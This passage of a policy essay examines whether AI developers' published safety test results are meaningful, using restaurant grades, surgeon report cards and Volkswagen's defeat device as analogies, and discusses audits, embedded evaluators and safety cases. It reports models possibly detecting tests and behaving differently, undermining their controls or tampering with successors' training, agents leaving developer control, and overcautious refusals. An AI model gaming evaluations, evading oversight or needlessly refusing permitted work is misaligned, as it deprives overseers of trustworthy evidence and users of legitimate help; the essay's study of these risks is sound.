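Later research overturned the finding on illness. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader extended the hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began. Admissions fell as the outbreak faded, and the earlier study had attributed that fall to the grades. Ho and his co-authors found similar "effects" when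 they ran the same analysis on other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

Their criticism concerned illness, so the evidence that diners paid attention to the grades still stands. How much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens is less clear. After grading began, a suspicious number of scores landed at or just above 90, which suggests that some inspectors were rounding up. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho had found a more extreme case in San Diego, where almost every restaurant had an A. Diners can't use a grade that every restaurant receives to choose between them, and readers likewise can't judge how dangerous a model is from a benchmark that every model passes.

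The case for publishing AI test results is weaker than it looked in 2003. The best-known evidence that disclosure makes people safer came from restaurant inspections, and it now shows only that disclosure changed where people ate and what inspectors wrote down.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass operations, by hospital and by surgeon. They adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look worse than they were. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's adjusted death rate had fallen by 41% between 1989 and 1992.

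David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite suspected that some of this improvement came from surgeons choosing healthier patients. A surgeon can see signs of frailty that do not appear in the data used for the adjustment. Turning away patients who show these signs improves the surgeon's published score, even if the surgeon operates no better than before.

*Is More Information Better?* (2003) tested this with the records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994, comparing the two states with states that published nothing. Its main innovation was to follow everyone admitted with a heart attack, including people who never had surgery. If surgeons were avoiding the sickest patients, the harm would show up in this larger group even as the surgical death rate improved.

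After the report cards were introduced, bypass patients in the two states became healthier by roughly 4% to 5% relative to those elsewhere, judged by their hospital spending in the year before. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, with the extra operations going mainly to healthier people. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, a real benefit of the report cards. But costs rose, and sicker patients had worse outcomes, including more heart failure. The paper concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

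AI developers can similarly improve a published test score by making the model safer, or by choosing easier tasks, limiting the tools the model can use, or spending less effort on elicitation. Reporting how often a model refuses hazardous questions may also push developers to block harmless ones. The overcautious classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have scored well on that measure at launch.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

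American carmakers run most of their own emissions tests and report the results to the Environmental Protection Agency, which repeats some of them. The agency defines the test procedure in detail, so its rules are much stricter than SB 53 in this respect. Volkswagen's diesel cars still passed, because their software detected when they were being tested and reduced emissions during the test.

In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They published their findings in 2014. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had met the standard for nitrogen oxides in a laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

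The cause was software that recognised a laboratory test from signals such as speed and the position of the steering wheel, and turned on the cars' full emissions controls only then. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, then confessed in September 2015 after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017, the company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, on top of the cost of buying back cars and compensating owners.

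The Volkswagen case gives some support to publication, because the company was severely punished for making false statements to a regulator. But the published results were worthless for years, and reading them more carefully would not have helped. The fraud came to light because outsiders could get the same cars that customers drove and test them independently, and because officials could keep new models off the market until Volkswagen explained the discrepancy.

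### What AI has and lacks

These cases suggest that publication works best when the measure is simple, the audience can act on it, and the reporting party does not control the test. Los Angeles largely met all three conditions, but even there the benefit to health is unproven.

AI safety has no simple measure yet. "Below CB-2" refers to one company's own category, unlike the letter grades in Los Angeles restaurants, where an A meant the same score everywhere. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, argue for a standardised and independently verified system for tracking the harms AI causes. The public would find that easier to follow than a 200-page system card. It would help less with catastrophic risks, where testing is meant to allow action before there is any harm to track. A single prominent number is also easier to manipulate,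 as the surgeons showed.

Published test results have an audience, but the customers best placed to punish a developer have little reason to do so. A diner who ignores a restaurant's C grade for hygiene may get sick, but someone who uses an AI model for programming bears almost none of the extra risk if that model could also help a terrorist. The people who do bear it may never have used the model. Bommasani and colleagues similarly note that individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society as they can choose to wear a seat belt. Some customers may even prefer the riskier product, especially after a model needlessly refuses a request, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in molecular biology, so market pressure could reward weaker safeguards.

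Large customers, insurers, investors and governments have stronger reasons to care, and a government can make disclosure a condition of buying a model. But these readers need different information. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask what companies should publish, for whom, and which decisions it should inform. Wallace works at Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that has published its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it. They discuss Anthropic's reports on how criminals and armed groups misuse its models, which are written to help governments, security teams and other developers disrupt similar threats. A security team that reads about a new method of attack knows what to look for, but someone who reads that a model scored 0.81 on a virology task has no obvious next step.

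AI compares worst with restaurants and cars on who controls the tests. County inspectors graded the restaurants, and even Volkswagen had to follow a procedure the government had written. AI developers choose their own tests, run most of them, and decide what counts as passing. Outsiders can test a model once it is public, as the West Virginia researchers tested cars, but they usually get the version with its safeguards switched on. Companies' terms of service have also discouraged such testing. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection for independent evaluators.

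AI models may also be able to behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, which could make tests understate the danger. Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to cheat, so the company's reports were lies that the law could punish. But a model might learn to behave differently under test without the developer intending or knowing it. The developer's report would then be honest but wrong, and a ban on false statements would do nothing to correct it.

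## The case for independent checking

Volkswagen's fraud came to light because researchers tested the cars themselves. Advocates of independent checking likewise argue that an AI developer's report on its own model does not make the developer accountable until someone outside the company can check it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes this its first objection to copying California's SB 53 into federal law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks but assigns nobody to check that they do. The state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers or the attorney general's own suspicions to discover a breach, so the group expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases.

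Supporters of publication partly agree. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that Bommasani and colleagues, whose reasoning SB 53 follows, also called independent verification necessary. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a duty to publish is worth much while verification remains optional.

"Checking" can mean several jobs. An auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, and might find that staff skipped a required test. A third-party evaluator tests the model itself, and might find that the company's testers got a misleadingly low score because of poor elicitation. Outsiders working inside the company might find something missing from its report, such as a worrying result from a model that only employees use. A company can pass an audit by perfectly following a weak framework, and testing a finished model reveals little about how the company behaved while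 building it.

### Auditing a company's promises

Illinois is the first state to require audits. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, explains that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

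The auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The audit report also covers the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. Illinois officials therefore first see a redacted report, while the EU's AI Office normally receives the full Model Report.

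The two law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Levi and colleagues write that it covers the developer's obligations under the Act, while Morrison Foerster writes that it covers the framework requirements. On the wider reading, an auditor would also check whether the published summaries of test results match what the company found, but on the narrower one, the auditor might never compare them. Neither firm mentions what the auditor has a right to see, and an auditor who works only from documents the developer selected could easily miss a test the developer left out.

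Similar audit requirements failed in California and New York. In 2024, amendments to California's SB 1047 would have required third-party audits from 2028, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. The state's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

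Illinois also protected its audit requirement from being replaced by a weaker federal one. All three state laws let a developer meet some duties by complying with an equivalent federal regime. Morrison Foerster notes that only Illinois requires that regime to include independent audits.

The trade groups argued that the requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, audit methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that everyone has until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for auditors. There are early signs of a market. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators, alongside SecureBio. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California enacted two laws in September 2026,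 one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and one creating a registry of evaluators. But the lack of safety standards is a harder problem than the lack of auditors. AI safety has nothing similar to the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors use to check a company's books.

Illinois avoids that problem by having auditors check each company against its own promises. One objection is that they will only check paperwork. For Claude Opus 5.5, for example, an auditor could confirm that Anthropic ran the tests its framework called for, compared the results with the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons and published its reasons, but would have no basis for objecting that Anthropic had set CB-2 too high. Some companies promise even less in their frameworks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes one that says the company "may also solicit external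 expert input", which no company could violate because it requires nothing.

Audits could encourage vaguer frameworks, because a company that promises less has fewer commitments to break. Americans for Responsible Innovation would counter this by letting federal agencies set standards that every framework must meet. Even a narrow audit has some value, though, because a competent auditor should notice if a developer skipped a test it had promised to run. Under California's law, the public would probably have to wait for an employee to speak up.

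### Testing the models again

An outside group that tests a model does not have to accept the company's framework or its choice of tests. SecureBio produced its first findings on GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, and its work led OpenAI to strengthen a layer of safeguards before release. An auditor reading OpenAI's files would probably have found nothing wrong, because OpenAI had not broken a promise.

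The US government also tests models, under voluntary agreements. In August 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, giving it access to major new models before and after release. In 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The test improved the product, but the public heard about it because OpenAI chose to describe it. A company can also decline to sign such an agreement.

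Outsiders can test a model without an agreement with the developer once it is on sale, but they can rarely check the developer's reported test results on biological weapons. An evaluator needs the dangerous questions, experts to judge the answers and usually a version of the model with its safeguards off, which only the developer can supply.

Even then, testers cannot detect some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version shortly before release is too late. A model could do serious damage while only the developer's staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents arose well before any final version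 existed, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do such work inside companies, but the Hugging Face breach is still a strong example.

### Working inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to six staff from METR. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. Anthropic says it cannot make all its safety evidence public, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that evidence and publish reasoned conclusions about it. It also says evaluators should own no equity in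 the company they assess.

METR's work on the speed of Anthropic's research shows what this kind of access can add. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

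Anthropic judges the automation of its research partly by whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public wording was not false, since 1.97 is less than 2. A ban on false statements would not have affected it, and an auditor might well have accepted it. Nobody outside the company could have tested it, because it described internal work. Readers learned how close the judgement was because METR had seen both versions.

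METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and its terms let it reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

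Redactions had mattered less a few months earlier, when METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside their developers' control. Apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Heavy redaction may be hard to avoid in the later study because it dealt with how fast a company can improve its models, which competitors want to know.

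When this much is redacted, the public has to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to this kind of arrangement, although she works at METR. She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell which evaluators are good. Otherwise a company could hire friendly evaluators and few people would notice.

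Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" and "auditing." Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions as scientists do. This is a serious objection to relying mainly on audits, but it strengthens the case for giving outsiders inside access, since investigators need evidence that companies have not published.

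#### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-level access. The pilot the company announced in November has four assessors, each working within an agreed scope: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

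The assignments are specific and short. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors, according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look at training, testing and internal use, and at whether the models' reasoning would reveal such an attempt. Apollo considers the right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential condition. Transluce, a research group, has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

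NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. An assessor with a fixed question can answer it well and still miss the most important problem because nobody thought to include it in the scope.

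#### Security and independence

Companies have a legitimate security reason for limiting access, since every outside team that knows their secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. OpenAI has assessors work in a secure environment on its premises, so that less material has to leave the building. Precautions like this make access slower and more awkward, but they address most of the security concern.

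Independence is harder to secure. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

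METR's published work suggests, reassuringly, that it is willing to criticise. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later. But Gyges is right that Anthropic could revoke such access. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners because it dislikes their findings.

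### Evaluators assigned by the state

On December 7, 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would amend SB 53 so that the state assigns embedded evaluators to large developers instead of leaving that choice to the companies. *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), published by her office, presents the bill as a response to the past year's incidents, which the public learned about largely because companies volunteered the information.

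AB 1 would widen the law in several other ways. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally, as well as before releasing it. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever its revenue. The computing threshold would fall to 10²⁵ operations, the EU's figure, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects lawmakers to fix some technical problems.

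The bill would also let California's Office of Emergency Services act on evaluators' findings by ordering a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. Attorney General Rob Bonta is one of the bill's sponsors, which is unusual and improves its chances. However, a draft federal law would block state rules on the development of AI models for three years.

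If AB 1 passes, California will need enough qualified people to staff a team at every large developer. Many of the obvious candidates already work at organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which now operate inside the companies on terms the companies set. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to go easy on it, even if the state made the assignment. Johnson lists conflicts of interest among the problems lawmakers are still learning about. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. OpenAI's pilot already has rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods, and a state scheme would need rules at least as strict.

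## The case for requiring a risk argument as well as scores

Evaluators working inside a company can confirm a model's score on a virology test and still not know whether the model is safe to release. The release decision depends on how likely people are to cause severe harm with the model, and someone has to reason from the test score to that likelihood. Supporters of a third position want developers to write that reasoning down so that others can check it for mistakes.

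The most developed form of risk argument is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case's conclusion to the particular setting in which people will use the system. A different setting can change that conclusion. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so testing it without safeguards gives one score for both. But anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A reader could not tell from that score alone which version is safe to offer to whom.

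A safety framework is a policy for the whole company, so it doesn't show whether a particular system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends adding a safety case for each system, in which the developer can explain how it applied the more subjective parts of its framework.

### What a score can show

A low score on an easy test is good evidence of safety. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to guide anyone through the much harder work of making a weapon. But this holds only if the testers tried hard to get correct answers from the model. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low, but a reader who saw only the scores would not have known the techniques were missing.

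A high score on an easy test is much less informative than a low one. An attacker needs materials, practical skill and time as well as textbook knowledge, and the test covers only the knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones would pass a quiz. A pass would then multiply the odds that a model is dangerous by only 1.1, while a fail would cut them to a tenth. If only 10% of harmless models could pass, a pass would raise the odds almost tenfold. The same quiz therefore becomes less informative as harmless models improve.

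According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance in October 2024 and began requiring a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. The drawback is that such a case depends more on judgement. By February 2026, Anthropic had conceded that ruling out its threshold for automating AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

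### From a test to a decision

A complete risk argument describes a threat scenario, links the test results to it, accounts for safeguards, states what remains uncertain and explains the decision.

The scenario describes the attacker and what they lack. For novel weapons, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities, trying to make a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

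The developer then has to explain why its tests reveal anything about such a team. A multiple-choice quiz doesn't involve laboratory work, failed experiments or colleagues. A trial in which people plan a harmless research project is closer to the scenario, but the developer still has to argue that the project resembles a dangerous one.

Safeguards can fail in places the developer never considered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such case. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic overlooked the platforms on which contractors gave feedback on its models, a gap that a reader comparing benchmark scores could not have spotted. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Even so, it revised its estimate of what the risk had been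 in February from "very low" to "low", and warned that it probably had other gaps it didn't know about.

A good argument also lists the ways it might be wrong. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic broke its case on misaligned models into eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. One limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If that proved true, a reader could see which claims depended on the models behaving naturally during tests.

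Finally, the developer has to explain why it is going ahead. Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain whether a model's benefits justify the risks. The company may also argue that its model adds little risk because competitors' models are already dangerous. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must both approve the report.

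### Risk Reports, safety cases and Model Reports

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February 2026 in version 3 of its RSP, which also dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It had amended the policy four times by July. A Risk Report differs from a system card in covering every publicly available model, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

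The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the report is so heavily redacted that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders can largely decide whether either condition holds. The Trust has been able to request a review since April, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report and urged it to do so next time.

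When a full review takes place, the reviewer has fairly strong rights. The reviewer sees the report with almost no redactions, has 30 days to comment, and can publish criticism of the argument and the redactions. Anthropic has also invited reviews that its policy did not require, including one in which METR found the February report's argument about automated research inadequate.

That review shows how a written argument gives critics much more to correct than a bare rating of "very low" would. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but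 largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It repeated its criticism in an updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which took account of changes Anthropic planned to make.

OpenAI has concentrated on risks that arise during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour, which makes AI harder to analyse rigorously than aircraft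 or nuclear plants. By November it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. This approach addresses a danger that a system card written at launch would miss, but a safety case can make a company answerable to the public only if outsiders can read it.

The EU Code comes closest to making a risk argument compulsory, because it requires every Model Report to contain a justification. Anthropic cannot rewrite the Code the way it has often rewritten its own policy. However, the justification goes to the AI Office, so the public may never see it.

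### What a laboratory trial adds to a biology score

In biology, a model's test score can be a poor guide to the real threat it poses. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for biological and chemical weapons, and it later explained that it takes such precautions when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the results of a study, conducted between June and August 2025, that tested whether AI models of the time helped beginners in a real laboratory.

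A randomized trial assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet while attempting tasks that together imitate a laboratory method of producing viruses. The main measure was completion of the core set of tasks, which four people (5.2%) achieved in the AI group and five (6.6%) in the internet group. The trial found no sign that the models helped novices finish the work, even though the models perform strongly on biology benchmarks.

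So few people finished in either group, though, that the trial would probably not have detected an effect even if AI had doubled the completion rate. Some other results favoured AI. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

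The trial is good evidence that models with high benchmark scores in mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It provides little evidence about Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out more than a year later, or about a team that already has trained scientists. A developer that cited the trial in a risk argument would have to explain why the result still applied to a newer model and a more capable attacker.

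### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. Much of the published evidence came from the exercise in which people had 16 hours to plan research with the model's help. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. According to system card passages quoted by Mowshowitz, 13 of the 16 people working on bacteriophages said they could not have finished in that time without the model, as did 14 of the 16 working on a rare-earths problem.

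The best-rated plan came from a team of bacteriophage experts, which fits Anthropic's view that the model had not made expertise unnecessary. Other details make the low feasibility scores less reassuring. The teams had trouble with the software around the model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. A group with better tools might have produced better plans. The team in Anthropic's threat scenario would also have far longer than 16 hours. The participants' belief that the work would have been impossible without AI is weak evidence of danger, since people are poor judges of how much a model helps them. METR raised the same problem with Anthropic's staff survey.

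The change in the definition of CB-2 complicates the judgement further. The May 2026 version requires more help from the model than the February version in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), but it also covers more weapons. The February version covered only weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the new one includes weapons that could do about as much. Mowshowitz called the new version strictly harder to cross, but a model that could replace the experts needed for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 would cross it and might not have crossed the old one.

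Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but doubts the method. Each model does slightly better than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether the total is enough. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' usual failures, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". Comparing each model with its predecessor works well while progress is gradual, but it offers little protection if only one missing skill, such as judging which technical details matter, keeps the plans from working.

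### The objection that arguments persuade too easily

Critics reply that arguments are much harder to compare than scores. A journalist can directly compare two companies' results on the same benchmark, but in their risk arguments the companies may assume different attackers, rely on different evidence and use "low" to mean different things. Anthropic concedes in its policy that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is.

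A risk argument also gives its writers more room to persuade than scores do. They know which conclusion would allow the release, and they choose the scenarios, the evidence and the order of presentation. A long, careful document can make a weak conclusion look well supported. METR had private information and specialist staff, but its review still came out about ten weeks after the February Risk Report, when Anthropic had already described a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Few journalists or customers could do such a review.

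These are good reasons not to accept an argument in place of scores, but scores have a similar weakness. A developer that publishes only numbers still chooses which tests to run and which results to emphasize, and it doesn't have to explain why. METR could identify the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic had explained the basis for its conclusion.

Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. A rule could also require developers to state, before testing, which results would change their verdict. Developers would then have to answer Mowshowitz's question about what higher number would have triggered CB-2, and they would find it harder to explain away a bad result afterwards. They might set the number too high, but outsiders could object before the model went on sale.

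## The case against state reporting mandates

Some opponents of the state laws think governments should not make AI developers report on safety tests at all. When the White House set up a voluntary testing scheme in June 2026, it said that overseeing models would be overreach with "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Others accept a duty to report but favour preemption, in which Congress would write the duty into a federal law that overrides the state ones.

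Some of the objections below support only one of these positions. Free-speech protections bind Congress as much as California, and publishing dangerous details helps attackers whether a state or the federal government requires it. People who rely on those arguments would have trouble defending a similar federal law. The objection that state rules conflict, however, supports a single national rule, which could be strict.

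### Different rules in different states

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order President Trump signed in December 2025, warns of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that would be especially hard on start-ups. *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls a light-touch federal framework essential.

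So far, this complaint is weak when applied to test results. Only California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws for frontier models, and all three require the same four summaries, so a developer can publish one report for all three. Start-ups don't have to provide summaries until their revenue passes $500 million. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, found the same four core duties in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them.

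The laws do differ in other ways, such as their deadlines for reporting incidents and Illinois's audit requirement. A company can comply with all of them by always following the strictest rule, but then a single state sets policy for the whole country.

State laws may also diverge. A Michigan bill would cover developers based on their spending on computing, regardless of revenue. In California, AB 1 would lower the computing threshold to a tenth of its current level. Another new California bill, SB 27, would require monthly reports on how developers divide computing resources between reducing risk, research and serving customers, Newsweek reports. If these bills pass, one report will no longer satisfy every state. CSIS still considers the state experiments useful because the strictest bills have failed and the moderate ones have become law, giving Congress a model.

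The strongest argument against state control concerns national security. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, says states should not regulate AI development because it crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and security. The National Security Agency knows more about cyberattacks than California's Office of Emergency Services does. But SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their results, and state officials don't have to judge them. The argument is more persuasive against AB 1, which would let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model.

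The December order also says that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate business outside the state. The Supreme Court made that harder to argue in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of those pigs.

### What compliance costs

Opponents often mention cost, but no one seems to have published an estimate of what the three reporting laws cost developers. Neither the December order nor the March recommendations give a figure. Developers have been writing reports under SB 53 for almost a year, so they could now say what they spend.

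The cost is probably small for the companies that must provide the summaries. If compliance cost $5 million a year, for example, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that had just reached the $500 million threshold and 0.01% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Most of the largest developers were already publishing system cards.

The staff time that reporting takes may matter more than the money. The people best able to explain a biology test are usually the ones who run it, so paperwork takes them away from testing. Audits will take more of their time, and Illinois developers won't know how much until 2028.

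### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The December order required the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose or report information. The law firm Alston & Bird thought the reporting laws might survive a First Amendment challenge, because companies already have to report on workplace safety, drug trials and chemical plants. It also noted, as a weakness, that SB 53 covers risk assessments and plans that companies have traditionally kept internal.

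A 1985 Supreme Court ruling gave governments fairly wide freedom to make businesses disclose plain facts about what they sell. Opponents' best precedent is a 2024 decision by the federal appeals court that covers California, which ruled against part of a state law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found that this requirement probably forced the companies to express opinions on controversial questions.

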